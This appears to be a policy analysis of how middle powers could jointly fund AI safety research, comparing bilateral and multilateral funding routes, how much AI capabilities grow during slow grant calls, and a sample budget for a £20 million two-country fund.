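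*Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for proposals from the Astralis Foundation, a charity, offers about $10 million for work on how middle powers can help make advanced AI safe. Most grants will be between $100,000 and $2 million, and the deadline is 23 October 2026. The foundation suggests that these countries could serve as independent evaluators or as neutral parties that verify agreements between others. Leicht, a firm critic of earlier safety campaigns, is one of its six advisers and evidently sees work worth funding.

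### Pairs and larger groups

Governments could also put the money into a multilateral institute. *Enhancing International Cooperation in AI Research* (Zhang, Lawrence and colleagues, 2022) proposed one that the United States and its allies would fund and govern together, with a laboratory at an American university. The paper cites a study of research from ten countries and regions between 2010 and 2019, in which papers with authors from four or more countries were the most likely to be highly cited, followed by papers from three countries and then from two. This is weak evidence against bilateral work, because large teams tend to be cited more anyway.

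An American host would also be a risk for the middle powers. Under a ban like the one on two Anthropic models in June 2026, a Japanese scientist could be barred from using a model in a building that Japan was helping to pay for. A host such as Canada or Switzerland would reduce this risk but couldn't remove it while the models are American.

Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, already has experienced reviewers and standard contracts. Countries outside the EU can become associated by paying into the programme, and their researchers can then compete for grants. Britain has done this, as have Canada and South Korea, though those two joined only the part that funds collaborative projects. A standard project needs partners in at least three countries, one of them an EU member, so a Canadian and a Korean team would have to find a partner in the EU. Their project would also have to fit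 a topic chosen by the EU. For teams that can meet both conditions, Horizon Europe is probably better than a new bilateral fund, but it ends in 2027 and countries outside the EU will have to negotiate entry to its successor.

The 24 signatories of the US-led Pax Silica, including Japan, South Korea and the EU, cooperate on supply chains for AI, from minerals and chips to computing and models. Pax Silica might help a safety team obtain chips, but it doesn't fund safety research. Membership might also limit what else a country may join. According to Brookings, a draft State Department letter from the summer of 2026 ruled out membership in "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target was a Chinese-led AI organisation, but the wording could cover other groups. Nobody outside the department seems to know whether officials sent the letter.

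A small research fund is unlikely to provoke Washington. Japan and South Korea could test open-weight models together without contradicting their Pax Silica commitments. A joint rule that kept untested American models out of both markets would be much riskier. Brookings thinks the United States might respond to a large middle-power programme by restricting chips or cloud services.

The usual argument for starting with two countries is speed. RUSI recommends a bilateral agreement first and a wider one later, and Chatham House thinks small groups may coordinate more easily than the EU. The European Commission announced its plan for large AI computing centres in February 2025 and took more than 17 months to open the tender, in July 2026. But that was a multibillion-euro construction project, and a research call should be much quicker. Trust is a better reason to work in pairs, since two governments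 can share sensitive findings more easily than ten.

The drawback of working in pairs is duplication. If each side assigned two full-time people, the 45 possible agreements between the International Network's ten members would occupy 180 people, almost as many as work at the British institute. Several pairs would probably write similar tests without knowing it. A pair can avoid most of this waste by publishing its tests and letting the network adopt the good ones.

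Bilateral agreements also tend to leave out poorer countries. None of the eight agreements between middle powers' institutes includes a partner in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. Larger groups are not always more inclusive. According to Schwab and colleagues, eleven countries from outside the Council of Europe helped to negotiate its AI convention. Five were Latin American but none was African, and Cameroon and Ghana became observers only after the text was final. Leaving poorer countries out also weakens safety tests in their languages.

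### How far AI moves during a call

A slow call is a bigger problem in AI than in most sciences. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reports that time horizons on its mostly software tasks double about every 3.6 months. At that rate, time horizons grow by a factor of 2^(n/3.6) during a delay of n months.

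The table applies this rate to four ways of funding research. The Horizon Europe row is based on a call that stays open for four months, followed by the programme's target of eight months from the closing date to a signed grant.

| Funding route | Period measured | Months | Doublings | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astralis Foundation | Application to final decision, at most | 1.8 | 0.5 | 1.4 times |
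| Alignment Project | Launch to announcement of grants | 7 | 1.9 | 4 times |
| Horizon Europe | Opening of call to signed grant | 12 | 3.3 | 10 times |
| French-German-Japanese call | Opening of call to start of projects | 15.5 | 4.3 | 20 times |

If agents could handle two-hour tasks when the French-German-Japanese call opened, they would handle 40-hour tasks by the time the projects began. With a seven-month call, they would handle tasks of about eight hours. A team that proposed to study how people supervise an agent through a two-hour task might have to revise its plan either way, but it could keep much more of the original with the seven-month call.

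The comparison is a little unfair to the slow call, because the pandemic delayed it. The fast call was also slightly slower than it looks, because some teams still had to hire after the announcement. The future doubling rate is also uncertain. If time horizons doubled every seven months instead, the 15.5-month wait would span 2.2 doublings, and time horizons would grow about fivefold rather than twentyfold.

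Some projects' results also go out of date faster than others. A mathematical proof about groups of AI agents should hold for later models if its assumptions still do, but a measurement of one model's hacking ability may be mostly of historical interest within a year. Speed therefore matters most when a joint call funds evaluations.

A faster call has limited benefit because the research takes longer than the selection. A three-year project spans ten doublings at METR's rate. Cutting the wait from 15.5 months to seven would still leave 43 months between the call's opening and the final report, down from 51.5. Letting teams change their models and questions every six months would probably help more.

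### What £20 million could buy

Suppose two countries each put £10 million into a four-year joint fund. They spend 60 percent on research grants, 20 percent on fellowships, 15 percent on computing and 5 percent on administration. Each grant costs £450,000, about the Alignment Project's average, and each fellowship costs £250,000, the maximum for the AI Metascience Fellowships. The middle column of the table shows what this buys.

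The 5 percent for administration is the most doubtful figure. The last column shows the budget with the ratio from Austria's bilateral agreements instead, £1 of administration for every £4 of research. The extra £3 million comes out of the grants, and the other figures stay the same.

| Budget line | Base case | Administration at Austria's ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Research grants | £12 million, 26 projects | £9 million, 20 projects |
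| Fellowships | £4 million, 16 fellows | £4 million, 16 fellows |
| Computing | £3 million | £3 million |
| Administration | £1 million | £4 million |

In the base case, the grants leave £300,000 unspent, which would pay for travel between the teams. If a researcher costs £100,000 a year, the projects and fellowships together support about 39 full-time people over the four years, or roughly 20 in each country. That could be a large increase for a country that now has 30 full-time safety researchers, provided the money brings in new people instead of paying existing ones to change projects.

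At an assumed price of £2 per chip-hour, the computing budget buys 1.5 million chip-hours, enough to train about 100 small models with 7 billion parameters each. These could be trained in 50 pairs, each comparing filtered with unfiltered training data. At the same price, training one model at California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations would cost about £139 million, seven times the whole fund. The money is therefore enough for serious work on open-weight models but not for building a frontier model.

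The two countries could instead fund research separately. With the same prices and percentages, each could pay for 13 projects and 8 fellows, for the same total of 26 and 16. A joint fund doesn't pay for more research, so the partnership has to make the projects better, for instance because a Korean team repeats a Canadian evaluation and finds a mistake, or because one country has a supercomputer that the other lacks. If administration cost as much as in Austria but stayed at 5 percent for domestic funds, each of the 20 joint projects would have to be worth 30 percent more than a domestic one to make up for the six lost. A single review panel and one set of forms would help keep costs near the base case.

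The fund should hold back some of its grants at the start. It could choose 13 two-year projects in the first call and keep the money for the other 13 for a second. Those later projects would have to start by month 24 to finish within four years, so if selection takes seven months, the second call could open in month 17. By then, at METR's rate, time horizons would have grown about 26-fold since the first call opened, and the panel could choose subjects that nobody had thought of at the beginning.

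The fellowships are the easiest part to open to other countries. Reserving four of the 16 for researchers from places such as Kenya or Brazil would cost the fund £1 million and leave six for each founding country. Fellows would spend at least six months with a team that runs its own models, so that they could do the same when they returned home.
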